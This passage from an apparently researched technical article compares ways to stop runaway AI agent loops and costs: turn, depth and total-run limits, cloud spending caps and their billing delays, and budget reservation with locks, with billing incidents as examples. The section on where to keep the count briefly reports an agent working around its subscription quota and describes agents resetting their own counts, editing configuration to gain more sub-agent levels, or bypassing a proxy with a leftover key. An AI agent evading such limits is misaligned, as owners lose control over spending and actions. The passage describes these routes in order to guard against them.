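The limit also doesn't count repetition inside a step. Hou and colleagues used their analyser to search agent code for missing limits and found an example in an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a request for "a real output" and calls the model again, with no maximum number of retries. The code appears to be a single LangGraph step. If so, even a thousand retries would not increase the count.

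The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, counts each pass through the loop of model and tool calls as a turn. It raises an error if a run exceeds `max_turns`, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. OpenAI's *Runner* lists a default limit, and Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the reference for a 2025 version, gives it as 10.

In this library, one agent can hand the conversation to another without leaving the loop, so two agents that keep handing it back and forth should reach the turn limit. Ash and Flux, the agents that talked for nine days, wouldn't have reached such a limit, because each Discord message started a new run.

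CrewAI, another framework, limits how many iterations an agent can spend on one task, after which the agent has to give its best answer. The default is unclear, since CrewAI's *Agents* gives 20 and its *Customize Agents* gives 25. CrewAI also has optional limits on running time and requests per minute.

LangChain's agent framework also has an iteration limit, and Hou and colleagues note LangChain's warning that turning it off may cause an infinite loop. LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* documents a separate component that can count model calls within one run or across a thread, a stored conversation that may include many runs. The per-run and per-thread limits are both off until the developer sets a number.

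Coding agents also limit how deeply they can delegate. An agent can start a sub-agent to do part of its task, and the sub-agent may start others. rickhigh, in *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents*, reports that Claude Code allows five levels below the main agent and doesn't give agents at the fifth level the tool for starting more. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* also gives a default limit of five levels, which developers can't raise.

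| Limit | What it counts | Default | Does a follow-up job inherit the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph recursion limit | Steps in one graph run | Reportedly 25 | No |
| OpenAI `max_turns` | Turns in one run | 10 in a 2025 version | No |
| CrewAI `max_iter` | Iterations on one task | 20 or 25 | Probably not |
| LangChain run limit | Model calls in one run | None | No |
| LangChain thread limit | Model calls in one thread | None | Yes, if it uses the same thread |
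| Claude Code nesting limit | Levels of sub-agents | 5 | Sub-agents do, but scheduled jobs probably don't |
| OpenClaw nesting limit | Levels of sub-agents | 5 | Sub-agents do, but scheduled jobs probably don't |

### A new run starts at zero

A counter that belongs to one run disappears when the run ends. For example, LangGraph can show an agent how many steps it has left, but according to LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, this number lasts only as long as the graph run.

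If each check on the crashed build takes three model calls, a limit of ten turns will never stop the chain, because the turn counter restarts at zero with each run. OpenAI's library can save the conversation between runs, so the model may be able to read about 50 earlier checks even though the counter has reset.

LangChain's thread limit would stop this chain if every follow-up job used the same thread. With a limit of 100 model calls, an agent that started checking at 9:00 would reach the limit during its 34th run, at 14:30. If each job opened a new thread, every job would get its own 100 calls.

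Bubble, a service for building web applications with little or no code, uses an inherited depth counter. Its applications consist of workflows, which can schedule themselves or each other to run later. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* explains that each scheduled workflow gets a depth, the number of scheduling steps back to the workflow that started the chain. If a workflow's depth exceeds the limit, Bubble stops it, emails the application's administrators and logs the stop. The limit is set at 10 and has been on by default for new applications since July 1, 2024.

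Bubble's workflows create follow-up jobs in the same way as AI agents, though they aren't agents themselves. A workflow that adds one record to a database and schedules itself again would add ten records before Bubble stopped it. If two workflows took turns and only one added records, they would add five.

But a workflow can also schedule 1,000 others at once. All 1,000 have a depth of 1, so Bubble runs every one of them.

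A recurring timer could get around the counter in the same way. When Flux created a cron job to check for messages, that one timer could start any number of runs. If a scheduler counted each run as a direct child of the run that set the timer, they would all have a depth of 1 and could continue forever. An agent would reach the limit if each check scheduled the next one instead.

### Sixteen levels can hold 21 million runs

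When runs create more than one job each, the chain branches into a tree. If every run creates b jobs and the counter allows d levels, the total number of runs is

1 + b + b² + ... + b^(d−1) = (b^d − 1) ÷ (b − 1),

for any b above 1. The table uses a limit of 16 levels, similar to Lambda's threshold, with the one-second thumbnail function and the invented $2 agent from earlier.

| Jobs created by each run | Total runs | Lambda's charge for the thumbnail function | Cost of the $2 agent |
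|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | Less than $0.001 | $32 |
| 2 | 65,535 | $1.11 | $131,070 |
| 3 | 21,523,360 | $363 | $43,046,720 |

AWS doesn't publish these totals. They are inferred from the counting rule that Puthran and colleagues describe, on the assumption that all the messages one invocation sends carry the same count. In that case, each message has a record of its ancestors but not of its siblings, so a function can't add up the whole tree.

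A depth counter can be good enough for Lambda but inadequate for agents because each agent run costs much more. If each run creates two jobs, the thumbnail function costs about a dollar before the counter stops it, plus any charges from other services. The same number of agent runs at $2 each would cost more than Milkie Way's entire bill.

A depth counter works much better when each run creates only slightly more than one job on average. If that average is 1.1, 16 levels contain about 36 runs on average, which cost $72 for the agent at $2 per run.

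OpenClaw's defaults give a more realistic example than 16 levels. Each agent can have five active sub-agents at a time, and there can be five levels of them. In the worst case, the number of sub-agents is

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905.

OpenClaw also limits how many of these can run at once, so most might have to wait. But the whole tree doesn't share that limit. According to OpenClaw, every agent that starts sub-agents gets its own allowance, separate from the main agent's. The limit of five covers only active sub-agents, so an agent can start another whenever one finishes. So 3,905 is the most that can be active at once, and the total over a day could be higher.

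The developer can raise the number of sub-agents per agent to 20. The same five levels would then have room for 3,368,420.

### When a long chain is wanted

A lower limit keeps trees small but also stops useful chains sooner. If each run creates three jobs, the counter would have to stop the tree after four levels, which contain 40 runs, to keep it below 100. The same limit would stop the build-watching agent after its fourth check, at 9:30.

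Suppose a user wants an hourly check for a month, which takes 24 × 30 = 720 runs. With a limit of 16, a chain that starts at 9:00 makes its last check at midnight, and the scheduler rejects the 1:00 check. The user may not notice for weeks, because a monitor that has stopped can look like one that has found nothing wrong.

Raising the limit to 720 would let the monitor finish, but it would also allow a tree in which each run creates two jobs to reach 2^720 − 1 runs, a number with 217 digits.

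Bubble recommends high limits for intentional chains because stopping a bulk operation halfway can leave live data hard to repair. It suggests a limit of at least 1,000 for a workflow that processes a list of about 500 items one by one, and at least 5,000 for two workflows that take turns on such a list. The risk to live data would be a good reason to let an agent finish if it has updated half of a customer database, but a weaker one if it only checks a build.

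### What other limits can bound

A scheduler could limit the total number of runs that all the descendants of one task share. With a total of 100, a chain, a tree and any mixture of the two would all stop at 100 runs. The $2 agent could then spend at most $200, as long as $2 is really the most a run can cost. (Limits in money are a separate problem.)

The scheduler has to track which task each job belongs to, but not the job's depth. It has to check the total and add the new job in a single operation to prevent the simultaneous checks that Khan found with shared budgets.

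One branch could still use up the total before the others have started. The scheduler could prevent this by giving each task an allowance and dividing it among the follow-up jobs. A run with an allowance of 100 uses one and could give 33 to each of three jobs. A run with an allowance of n can pass on at most n − 1, so it and all its descendants can never exceed n runs in total. Each job can carry its own allowance, so the scheduler doesn't need a shared counter. But a branch that finishes early may leave part of its allowance unused while another branch runs out.

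Agent software that keeps a total like this seems to be rare. Ruflo, an open-source program for coordinating agents, comes fairly close. According to SkillsMP, an online directory of agent add-ons, it records the parent and depth of every sub-agent and allows four levels by default. Those records would be enough to count all the agents in a tree, but SkillsMP describes using them after a run, to work out what each part cost.

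A limit on simultaneous runs caps the rate of spending but not the total. If a task can have five runs at once and each takes ten minutes, it can complete 30 runs an hour, or 720 a day. At $2 each, that is up to $1,440 a day for as long as the loop continues. Milkie Way's default limit of 1,000 copies was of this kind, but it was much too high to help. A single chain has only one run active at a time, so this limit never affects it.

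A shared limit on simultaneous runs can also block useful work. If the limit is five, five agents that are each waiting for a sub-agent's answer may take up every slot, so no sub-agent can start. This could be one reason OpenClaw gives each agent a separate allowance. A scheduler could avoid the problem by not counting agents that are only waiting.

A minimum interval between runs also limits the rate. At one run every 20 minutes, a task can have at most 72 runs a day. But the interval has to apply to the whole task. If it applies only between a run and its own follow-up jobs, and each run creates two jobs, the number of jobs at each level of the tree can still double every 20 minutes, and the 16th level would start after five hours.

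A limit on pending jobs caps how many can be waiting to start at once. If a task can have at most ten pending jobs, a run that tries to create 1,000 gets only ten. This also makes cleanup easier, because once someone blocks new jobs, at most ten more will start. The limit doesn't cap the total number of jobs, since each job that starts makes room for another, and a chain in which each job creates the next needs only one pending job at a time.

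### Three agents under the same limits

Three invented agents show how differently these limits work in practice.

- An hourly monitor schedules its own next check. Its owner wants it to run for 30 days, which takes 720 runs.
- A research agent splits a question into three parts and gives each to a follow-up job, which splits its part into three again. This takes 13 runs of ten minutes each, but because of a fault, the jobs keep splitting their questions.
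- Two agents answer each other once a minute. Ten messages would settle the matter, but neither agent stops. They share one scheduler, which treats their conversation as one task.

| Limit | Hourly monitor | Research agent | Two agents answering each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns in each run | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop them |
| Inherited depth of 16 levels | Stops it after 16 of the 720 runs | Allows up to 21.5 million runs | Stops them after 16 messages |
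| 100 runs in total | Stops it on the fifth day | Stops it after 100 runs | Stops them after 100 messages |
| 5 runs at once | No effect | Allows up to 720 runs a day | No effect |
| 10 minutes between runs | No effect | Allows up to 144 runs a day | Allows up to 144 messages a day |
| 10 pending jobs | No effect | Refuses some jobs but doesn't stop it | No effect |

The depth counter works well only for the conversation, which is a single chain that should be short. The limit on total runs is the only one that stops both faulty cases at a modest cost, but 100 runs is too few for the monitor and more than the research agent needs.

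It would make more sense to set the total for each task when someone starts it. The monitor could have 720 runs at least an hour apart, which would cost at most $1,440 at $2 each. The research agent could have 30 runs, enough for the 13 it needs and some retries, with at most five at once. The conversation could have 20 messages. The minimum interval suits the monitor, but a ten-minute one would slow down the other two tasks. The last of the research agent's 13 useful runs couldn't start until two hours after the first.

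The person who starts a task may guess the total wrong, so reaching it should pause the work instead of discarding it. LangGraph can already do this within a run if the developer has set it to save the agent's state. The agent can then continue from the last completed step with a higher limit, as a reply to nirgi explains. A scheduler could similarly keep the refused job and ask the owner whether to allow another 20 runs. If software approved these requests automatically, the limit would only delay a runaway loop.

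When the two agents belong to different people, they may not share a scheduler or a record of the task. Either owner can still end the loop alone, because it needs both agents. For example, the mail or chat software could start the agent for at most 20 messages a day from any one sender, regardless of what the other side counts. The agent also wouldn't respond to a colleague's 21st message that day, so the software should let the owner raise the limit for particular senders.

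### Where to keep the count

The simplest way to carry a count from one run to the next is to put it in the instructions for the next job, for example "this is check 7 of 20". But the model writes those instructions and may, without any bad intent, restart the count at 1 when it begins a new stage of the work. The number may also disappear if the software shortens a long conversation.

An agent might also work around a limit to finish its task, as one user reported Codex did with its subscription quota. An agent that can start a new task or thread could likewise get around a limit on runs by starting one with a fresh allowance.

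The scheduler should therefore keep the count in its own storage, which the agent can't write to, just as it would write the stamps on the build checks itself. It could still let the agent read the total, which might help the agent plan its remaining runs.

The limit needs the same protection as the count. In LangGraph and OpenAI's library, whoever starts a run can choose its limit, so an agent that writes and runs the code to start its own runs could set it to 1,000. In OpenClaw, changes to the nesting limit also apply to existing sessions, and raising the limit can give agents the tools for starting sub-agents. This is convenient for an owner, but an agent that can edit the configuration file may be able to give itself more levels.

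Taking away a tool is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it. Claude Code does this at the fifth level, and OpenClaw does it at its lowest permitted level. But a coding agent can often run commands, and one of them may start another copy of the agent. That copy would probably count as a main agent at level 0, with five more levels below it. To prevent this, the developer has to block that command or run the agent under an account that can start new agents only through the scheduler.

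## Can a spending cap hold when bills arrive late?

A limit on the number of runs controls the bill only if someone knows the most that a run can cost. A limit in money doesn't require that figure, but the software that enforces it needs a current total of the agent's spending, which providers can take hours to calculate. Unlike a budget alert, a spending cap stops spending, but most providers apply it only to usage they have already counted, so the bill can still exceed the cap. A cap can also work in advance, by checking the remaining balance before each call and refusing any call that might exceed it.

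### How late the figures are

AWS's alert service, Budgets, relies on billing data that AWS updates at least once a day. AWS warns customers that their costs can pass the amount they chose before the alert arrives.

Actual costs on Google Cloud usually appear within a day but can take more than 24 hours, according to its *Manage spend cap budgets*. That is no faster than in 2020, when Milkie Way's bill arrived about a day late. To enforce its caps sooner, Google Cloud multiplies usage by the list price and ignores discounts. A customer with a 20% discount and a $100 cap would reach the cap after about $80 of actual spending.

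These quick estimates let caps on AI services take effect within minutes, according to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026). If Google Cloud has no quick estimate for a service, the cap takes effect only once the ordinary billing data arrives.

Developers pay to use Google's Gemini models through the Gemini API. According to Google's *Billing*, spending data in AI Studio, the website where developers manage their use of the models, can be up to about ten minutes late. The cost graphs there can take 24 hours to update, so a customer may reach a cap while the graph still shows money left.

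### Which caps exist

AWS now lets customers set a monthly spend limit for a project. When spending reaches that amount, AWS pauses the project until the customer raises the limit. Customers can also choose separate options that have AWS act earlier by blocking new resources, pausing idle ones or pausing the "top cost drivers", which can include databases and Lambda functions. Pausing doesn't end every charge, since AWS still bills for a stopped database's storage.

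Amazon Braket, an AWS service that rents out quantum processors, checks the price of a task before running it. Customers can set a spending limit for each processor. *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (AWS, 2025) explains that Braket checks each task before creating it and rejects any that would exceed the remaining budget. Pricing a task in advance is probably easier here than for a language model, because the customer chooses beforehand how many times the processor repeats the task. The limits don't cover simulators or ordinary computing on Braket, for which AWS refers customers to AWS Budgets.

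Google Cloud's spend caps cover the Gemini API, its Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. When a cap takes effect, Google Cloud blocks new requests but lets requests already in progress finish, and the customer pays for any overrun. The block ends at the start of the next month, so a loop whose timer is still set could then resume. An owner who lifts the block by hand to get a product working again may not realize that the cap won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

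The Gemini API also has spending caps. Developers can set one for each project, and Google sets another for the whole billing account. New customers normally pay in advance, and Google stops their access when their balance reaches zero. Processing delays can push the balance below zero, and Google then deducts the shortfall from the next payment. A prepaid balance limits the loss fairly well unless the customer turns on automatic top-ups, which need their own monthly limit.

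Cloudflare can enforce the daily limits on its free plan without calculating charges. The limits reset at midnight UTC, so a loop could start again then, but it would still cost nothing.

OpenAI has spending limits for each organization and Anthropic has them for each workspace, according to Khan, who compared them while developing a budget library called Token Budgets. Khan doesn't say how quickly either limit takes effect, so a developer who relies on one should test whether it refuses calls once spending reaches the limit, and how soon.

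| Control | What it covers | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets alert | Costs the customer selects | After a billing update, at least once a day |
| AWS monthly spend limit | One project | At the limit, or earlier if the customer chooses |
| AWS Braket limit | One quantum processor | Before each task |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project | Within minutes for AI services |
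| Gemini project cap | One project | After about 10 minutes |
| Gemini account cap | Every project on the billing account | After Google counts the usage |
| Cloudflare free plan | Each type of operation | When the day's allowance runs out |
| OpenAI and Anthropic limits | One organization or workspace | Khan gives no delay |

### An $18,392 bill on a $7 budget

In April 2026, Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, went to bed with a Google Cloud budget of A$10 (about US$7) and woke up to a bill for A$25,672.86 (about US$18,392), according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*.

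An attacker caused this bill, not a loop. Davies says nobody stole his API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer, although the headline attributes the bill to a forgotten key. Months before the attack, he had published an application from AI Studio on Cloud Run. The attacker found its public address and sent it more than 60,000 requests, and Google's software added Davies's key to each one. A runaway agent using the same key could have produced the same bill.

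The A$10 budget only triggered an alert. By the time Davies received it in the morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to his credit card. Another A$15,000 in charges arrived while he was talking to Google's support staff.

Davies's account also had a real cap. Google assigns each Gemini account to a tier, and his was in Tier 2, which has a monthly cap of $2,000. (The headline's figure of $1,400 is probably the same cap, read as Australian dollars and converted.)

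The cap failed because Google raised it during the attack. Under the rules Google listed that month, an account qualified for Tier 3 once it had paid $1,000 and 30 days had passed since its first payment. Google then upgraded the account automatically, usually within ten minutes. Davies's account passed $1,000 during the attack, and its cap rose to at least $20,000. The final bill was below $20,000, so the new cap didn't block any charges.

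The attacker's spending therefore raised the cap that should have stopped it. The same could happen to any Tier 2 account that is old enough if Google charges the customer's card before the account reaches its $2,000 cap, because an upgrade requires only $1,000. A month earlier, Google had made upgrades automatic and lowered the spending they require, as Stephen and Babar (2026) announced in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. These changes help a growing product avoid interruptions, but they make the account cap a poor safeguard against runaway spending.

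The same announcement introduced the project caps, which don't rise with the tier. Davies found nine safety features that he said should have prevented the bill but were off by default. Tom's Hardware doesn't list them. Google eventually waived the charge, and his bank returned the payments that had gone through.

### What a delay costs

A cap that acts late lets through roughly

overspend = spending per minute × delay in minutes.

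The table applies this to the Davies case and three examples from earlier sections. The report on Davies gives the timing of the charges only as overnight, so his row is based on the assumption that they arrived evenly over eight hours.

| Case | Spending per hour | Let through by a 10-minute delay | Let through by a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 agent that runs every 20 minutes | $6 | At most one run, $2 | $144 |
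| 1,000 copies of a 1 GB Lambda function | $60 | $10 | $1,440 |
| Davies's account | $2,299 | $383 | The whole bill |
| Milkie Way's database reads at their peak | $36,000 | $6,000 | Nearly the whole bill |

On these assumptions, a project cap of $7 would have reduced Davies's bill to about $390. Even the original $2,000 cap would have limited the bill to about $2,400, if it had the same delay.

A ten-minute delay seriously weakens a spending cap against a fast loop, but it hardly matters for an agent that schedules one job every 20 minutes. A single long run by that agent may be a bigger risk, because Google warns that long agent sessions can exceed a project cap.

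Milkie Way couldn't have put one of Google Cloud's new caps on its database, Firestore, because the caps don't cover that service. A cap on Cloud Run would have stopped the scraper, but only after Cloud Run charges reached the limit, and those charges were a tiny part of the bill.

Late data can also make it hard to tell whether the spending has stopped. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after they had deleted every API key. The extra charges may have been for earlier usage, but the developer couldn't have known at the time.

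### Reserving money before a call

A program can avoid waiting for the bill by reserving money before each call. Suppose an agent has $1.00 left and is about to send 20,000 tokens to a model and accept an answer of up to 4,000 tokens. Suppose also that the model costs $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million tokens in the answer.

1. The program estimates the highest possible cost. The input costs $0.10 and the longest permitted answer costs another $0.10, so the call can cost at most $0.20.
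2. It sets aside $0.20, leaving a balance of $0.80, and sends the request. If the balance had been only $0.15, it would have refused the call, and the provider would never have received it.
3. The model gives an answer of 1,000 tokens, which brings the actual cost to $0.125.
4. The program returns the unused $0.075, and the balance rises to $0.875.

If no call costs more than the program has set aside for it, total spending can't exceed the original $1.00. A late invoice doesn't matter, because the provider reports the number of tokens with each answer.

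This guarantee holds only if the estimate covers the whole input, the provider keeps to the answer limit, and prices stay the same. If the program returns unused money to the budget, the provider's token report must also be correct. The program could instead treat every reservation as spent, which would be safer but would use up the budget much sooner.

### Three agents and one dollar

Several agents can overspend a shared budget even if each one checks the balance first. Suppose three agents share $1.00, and each is about to make a call that costs $0.80. If all three read the balance before any of them records its spending, each reads $1.00 and makes its call. Together they spend $2.40, which is $1.40 over the limit.

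A test that runs the agents one after another wouldn't reveal this mistake. A would spend $0.80, and the program would correctly refuse B and C because only $0.20 was left.

As with a shared limit on runs, the program has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Programmers usually do this with a lock, which makes the other agents wait their turn. A reserves $0.80 and releases the lock before its call starts, so B and C then read the correct balance of $0.20.

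Khan reproduced the error with three agents that shared a budget of $0.0006. Each agent made one call that cost $0.00023, so the budget covered only two of the three calls. A Python program without a lock let all three through and overspent in each of 30 trials.

Three other versions never overspent in 30 trials each. Two used a lock, one written in Python and one in Rust. The third, Khan's Rust library, divided the budget among the agents in advance.

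Khan used a model setting that removes most of the randomness, so the 30 trials of each version were almost identical. They show how the error happens but don't measure how common it is. The program without a lock would have stayed within a budget of $0.0007, so it could seem safe for a long time and then fail when prices rise or someone adds a fourth agent.

The stricter versions did less work. The Python program with a lock reserved $0.00031 for each call, so the budget covered only one and the program refused the other two. It could have run two if it had made the second agent wait for the first to finish. The library gave each agent $0.0002, less than one reservation, and refused all three. After Khan raised the budget to $0.001, all three agents could run.

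For a single agent, a four-line counter in Python did as well as the library, with no overspending in 30 trials. The library's advantage is that Rust's compiler checks the code before it can run and rejects any that copies a budget or uses it again after giving it away. This protection doesn't depend on a programmer remembering to add a lock.

### Estimates that are too high or too low

Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call. If a call costs $0.10 and the program reserves $0.50, a $2 budget has room for only four calls at once. The program also refuses calls once the balance drops below $0.50, although the remaining money would pay for at least four more.

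In one test with a $0.05 cap, the library allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18. It spent $0.0404, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused. Khan projected that all 40 tasks would have cost $0.073 without a cap.

Adjusting the estimate based on earlier calls reduced the typical reservation to 2.11 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but added about one to two seconds to each call. That delay wouldn't matter for a job that runs every ten minutes, but it could be annoying in a conversation.

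Estimates can also be too low because some models produce reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for but doesn't see in the answer. Khan reports that these can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible text and that the limit on the answer doesn't cover them. In the earlier example, 20,000 hidden tokens would add $0.50 to a call for which the program had reserved $0.20.

The guarantee can hold again if the provider also enforces a limit on reasoning tokens and the program includes that limit in its estimate. At $15 per million tokens, for example, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds about 1.5 cents to the estimate.

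The provider's token report can also be wrong or missing, for instance if the program cancels an answer halfway through. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the real cost. Two-thirds of the sessions then exceeded their cap, and the average overshoot across all sessions was about 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by an average of 138%. Checking the actual bill after every three calls reduced that average to about 23%, but a program can't do that if the bill arrives a day later.

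### In the program, in a proxy or at the provider

A budget inside a program covers only that program's calls. A developer who runs several agents can send all their calls through a proxy, a server that passes requests on to one or more model providers. The proxy can keep a single balance for all the agents.

A proxy can overspend if it checks the balance after a call instead of before it. Khan gave several tools a budget of $0.02 and a task that kept retrying. LiteLLM, an open-source proxy, exceeded the budget in all 30 trials because it updated the total after each call, which let one call too many through. Turn and iteration limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen also failed every time because they don't measure money. Khan's library stayed within the budget every time.

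Exceeding a spending cap by one call is often acceptable. If each call costs at most $0.20 and the agent makes one at a time, it could spend at most about $2.20 under a $2 cap. With 50 calls in progress at once, the overspend could reach $10.

An agent that has the provider's key can bypass the proxy by calling the provider directly. In the Codex case from July 2026, the user had left the paid service's key in the agent's working folder. The proxy should keep the provider's key and give agents a separate key that works only with the proxy.

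A provider's cap still works when an agent bypasses the proxy, but it usually covers a whole account or project. The provider doesn't know which calls belong to which task, and its cap can't count money spent with a competitor. Khan recommends using both kinds of limit, with the provider's cap as a backstop for the proxy's more detailed ones.

### A balance that outlasts the run

Like a turn limit, a spending cap on each run resets with every follow-up job. An agent that runs every 20 minutes with a cap of $2 per run can spend $144 a day without exceeding its cap.

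A daily cap limits the rate of spending but not the total. With a cap of $2 a day, a forgotten agent can still spend $730 a year. One that runs a 7-cent check every hour would spend $1.68 a day, which never reaches the cap but adds up to $613 a year.

A cap on the original task can limit total spending only if the remaining balance is saved after each run ends. Khan's library keeps the balance in the memory of one running program, so the scheduler would need to store it instead. If a person started a task with $2, the scheduler would save that balance under the task's name. Every follow-up job would inherit the name but get no new money, and every model call in every run would reserve its cost from the same balance.

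Suppose each run of the build check costs 5 cents. The agent starts at 9:00 and checks every ten minutes, so $2 pays for 40 checks, the last of them at 15:30. If the build has crashed, the chain of checks ends then. The healthy three-hour build needs 19 checks, which cost 95 cents and leave $1.05 for publishing the new version. The $2 limit also holds if the agent creates ten jobs at once, since all ten draw on the same balance.

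Some tasks, such as monitoring a website, have no natural end. Their owner could combine a daily cap of $2 with a total cap of $60, so that a task spending the full $2 every day would need someone to approve more money after 30 days.

A shared balance is harder to maintain when runs are on different machines. A machine might crash after reserving $0.20 and never return the unused part. The scheduler could release the money after an hour, but the provider may already have charged for the call. It is safer to treat the money as spent until the bill shows otherwise. Khan describes a reservation service for many machines but hasn't built or tested a full version.

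The balance also has to cover the other services an agent uses, such as the kind of database that caused Milkie Way's bill. The scheduler could reserve a fixed amount for each database query, but this works only if something also limits how much each query can read.

### What a hard stop costs

A cap, like a limit on runs, can interrupt work halfway, and repairing a half-updated database may cost more than the cap saved. Google Cloud's rule about finishing requests in progress doesn't help much, since it covers only the current request and the rest of the task can still be cut off.

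The program could reserve part of the budget, perhaps 20 cents out of $2, so that the agent can save its progress and report where it stopped. The scheduler could also start a run only if the balance covers its highest expected cost. The task would then stop between runs, which is usually better than stopping partway through one.

One runaway job can also cut off every project on a shared billing account. When a prepaid Gemini balance reaches zero, the API keys in all the account's projects stop working at once. Reaching the account's spending cap has the same effect until the first day of the next month. If a loop reached that cap on 3 October, every product on the account would lose access to Gemini until 1 November, unless Google agreed to raise the limit. Milkie Way had a similar problem when Google suspended all its projects because one card was declined.

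In a forum post titled *URGENT*, a developer describes how this happened overnight in March 2026. An email at 02:59 reported that spending had reached 90% of the budget, and another at 05:26 reported 100%. By 07:12 Google had suspended the developer's access and the application had stopped working. The developer was asleep the whole time and disputes the usage behind the £127.70 bill.

A cap may also block calls when money seems to be left. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user reports that Google refused every call for 15 hours, although the account showed only ¥9,089 of usage. Late data could explain the low figure, but something else was probably wrong too, because the refusals continued into 1 September, when the monthly total should have reset to zero.

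AWS offers to pause the most expensive resources, but this could pause the wrong ones. A company's main database may cost $500 a month while a new loop has cost only $50. If AWS chooses by total cost, it could pause the database and leave the loop running. Choosing by how quickly each cost has risen would be more likely to catch the loop.

Developers can limit the damage by giving agents their own project with a low cap, separate from customer-facing products. The Gemini API's project caps allow this, but they don't reserve money for other projects. If the account has a cap of $2,000 and the product needs $1,500 a month, the agent projects' caps should total less than $500 to leave room for spending during the ten-minute delay. With a prepaid balance, developers can leave similar room or give the agents a separate billing account.
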